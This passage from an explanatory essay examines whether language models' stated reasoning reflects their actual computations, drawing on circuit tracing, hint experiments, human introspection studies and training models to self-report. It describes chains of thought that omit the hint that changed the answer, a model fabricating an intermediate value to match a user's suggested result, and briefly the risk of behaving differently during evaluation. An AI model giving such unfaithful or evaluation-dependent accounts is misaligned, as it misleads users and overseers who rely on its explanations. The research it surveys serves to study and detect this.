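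A graph can also predict the right answers through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The replacement model turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step routes that produced the same behaviour. A common training penalty that keeps the number of active features small made this more likely. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but it is a reason for caution about the Dallas graph, which contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. The swap to Sacramento supports the route through Texas, but the direct link could be an artefact of the method.

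Pafla and colleagues object more generally that researchers supply the concepts themselves when they group features and name the groups, and then risk treating those concepts as a discovery about the model. The grouping is a human choice. One of the "Texas" features responds mainly to law and government in Texas, and another team might have put it in a different group. But choosing a label can't make a network answer "Sacramento". The objection therefore gives reason to doubt that the groups are the network's only natural parts, but much less reason to doubt that something in them carries the information about the state.

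For 36 + 59, the traced account is therefore incomplete but better supported than the model's own account, whose only evidence is that people often add that way.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions what made the difference to the answer, researchers ask a question with and without a hint. If the answer switches to the hinted one, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

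In an early study of this kind in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of difficult reasoning questions. They hinted at an answer either by having the user suggest it or by including worked examples in which the right option was always (A). When the hints favoured wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

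Those models are now out of date. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and R1's 39%. So the reasoning sometimes identified the cause, but when it didn't mention a hint, a reader could conclude very little about whether the hint had changed the answer.

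In the more recent *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added lines such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer in roughly half of the cases. When they asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint, it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with Chen's, because it measures how often the model predicted any change, not how often it mentioned a hint that had changed its answer.

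Lindsey and colleagues traced what happens inside a model in such a case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't compute that cosine directly. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the researchers' graph of the model's computation, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. When they suppressed the features for these numbers, the model became less likely to write 0.8, and when they changed the user's answer, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

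The model also received a problem that needed the square root of 0.64. This time the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Two pieces of reasoning can therefore contain the same 0.8 and look equally plausible, even though only one describes a calculation the model performed.

The reasoning about the cosine also gives the user no further reason to believe that 4 is right, because the 0.8 was chosen to fit the 4. Column addition, by contrast, is a proof that anyone can check, however the network got its answer.

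A model may choose C without a hint and switch to B because of one. It may still write a sound argument for B, and B may be correct. The argument then explains why we should believe B, but it doesn't explain why the model chose B rather than C, because the same argument was available without the hint, when the model chose C. This is a more serious fault than leaving out the hint.

### Do people do any better?

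In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report the causes of their own choices either. In their best-known example, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% picked the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

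Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this situation infer a plausible cause of their choice from common beliefs about why people choose things, rather than observing the actual cause. This is why an outsider who knows only the circumstances often gives the same reasons. Lindsey and colleagues propose something similar for addition, where the model gives the account that people usually give.

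Later critics thought that the stocking study showed less than this. In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that researchers find such effects by comparing many people, whereas each participant knows only about one choice. If position had made no difference, about 25% of the shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right. If its only effect was to raise that share to 40%, then 25 of every 40 people who chose that pair would have chosen it anyway, and they were correct to say that position had made no difference to them. Position therefore explains the pattern across the shoppers but only some of the individual choices.

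Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that shoppers might compare pairs of stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. If the pairs are identical, a shopper who does this will choose the rightmost one. If she says she was comparing quality, she has described her steps correctly but hasn't said why they led to that pair rather than another.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the timing of a report also matters. People who think aloud during a task can give useful reports of what they are attending to, but if we ask them afterwards why they did something, they may have to guess. The model's two accounts differ in a similar way. It explained its addition only after it had answered, so the explanation couldn't have affected the 95. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the network takes it as input while producing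 the rest, so it can be part of what causes the answer. However, the cosine problem shows that a line in the chain may still not report where its numbers came from.

Anthropic also compares models with people, noting that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. That is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot can describe its own steps accurately just because it is fluent. But we can test a model much more thoroughly than a shopper, because we can run it again with one line of the prompt removed and no record of the first attempt. The hint experiments identify the cause this way.

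### Training a model to report

If a model's accounts don't match its computations because nothing in training made them match, perhaps training can correct this. Li and colleagues trained models to answer three types of question about a *target model*:

- What kinds of input activate this pattern inside the network?
- If we replaced the activations at this point with those from another prompt, would the output change, and to what?
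- If we removed this part of the prompt, would the output change, and to what?

The researchers could answer each question without asking any model to describe itself. For the first, they used existing labels for thousands of features, based on the texts that activate each feature. For the second, they used activation patching, for instance to test whether activations from "Rome is the capital of" would change the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" from "France" to "Italy". For the third, they removed the hints from multiple-choice questions. They then trained a copy of the target model on tens of thousands of questions of these three kinds, with their answers, and tested it on new ones. For comparison, they trained a different model in the same way.

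| Task | Trained copy of the target | Different model, same training | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing internal patterns | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predicting the effect of a patch | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The target was Llama-3.1-8B in the first row and Qwen3-8B in the other two, and each served as the "different model" for the other. For the first row, another language model scored each description out of 100 for how close it was to the existing label. In the other rows, an answer counts only if it is right about both whether the output changes and what it becomes.

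The low scores without training may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the task, so the different model is the fairer comparison. A narrower test is whether the copy correctly predicted if the output would change, which Li and colleagues scored with a measure called macro F1. If half the outputs changed, always predicting "no change" would score about 33 out of 100, and tossing a coin would score about 50. The trained copy scored 80 for patches and 87 for hints.

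Li and colleagues conclude that a model has *privileged access* to itself, meaning it can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. Their results for internal patterns suggest a weaker claim. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, scored 77.0 after the same training, no worse than the copy's 76.2. A much larger relative, Llama-3.1-70B, scored at most 74.1. Similar activations seem to help, as Li and colleagues also found, and a close relative can have those without being the same model.

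The trained copy isn't strictly describing itself, either, because training changes its weights and its answers are about the original model. Its accuracy also depends on the methods that supplied its training answers. Some of the labels for internal patterns were wrong, and a copy can learn to repeat them.

### Justification or report?

Pafla and colleagues think we shouldn't treat a chatbot's rationale as an explanation of its output. They allow that the rationale may name the factor the output depended on, but nothing guarantees this. On their view, it is just more text that the user has to interpret and check, like the first answer. Li and colleagues agree that ordinary models often describe themselves wrongly, but treat this as a fault that training can reduce.

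One way to tell whether a model's account is a report of what caused its answer or a justification of that answer is to ask whether the account would have been different if the cause had been different. The model's account of addition probably fails this test. The model would very likely have produced an account of carrying the 1 whatever method it had used, because that is how its training texts explain such sums. Its reply is therefore a justification of the answer, and a good one. The trained copy does much better. Its predictions about hints matched the experiment in about five cases out of six, so its answers to that question are reports, though imperfect ones.

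So Pafla and colleagues are right about the chatbots that most people use, but other sources of information lack a guarantee just as a trained model does. A thermometer can be wrong, and we trust it as far as we have tested it. The trained copy has been tested on only a few kinds of question, and being right about whether a hint mattered doesn't show that it could describe the steps of an addition.

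Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must always check a model's self-descriptions against experiments or measurements of the network. They worry that people could rely too much on these descriptions as they improve. They also think a model that understands its own workings might become better at deception, for example by behaving differently during an evaluation than in use.

They also suggest training in the opposite direction, so that a model's behaviour comes to match its explanations. A model that claims to carry the 1 would then learn to carry it. That would make its account true of later sums, but its earlier answer of 95 would still have come from a rough estimate and a memorised last digit.
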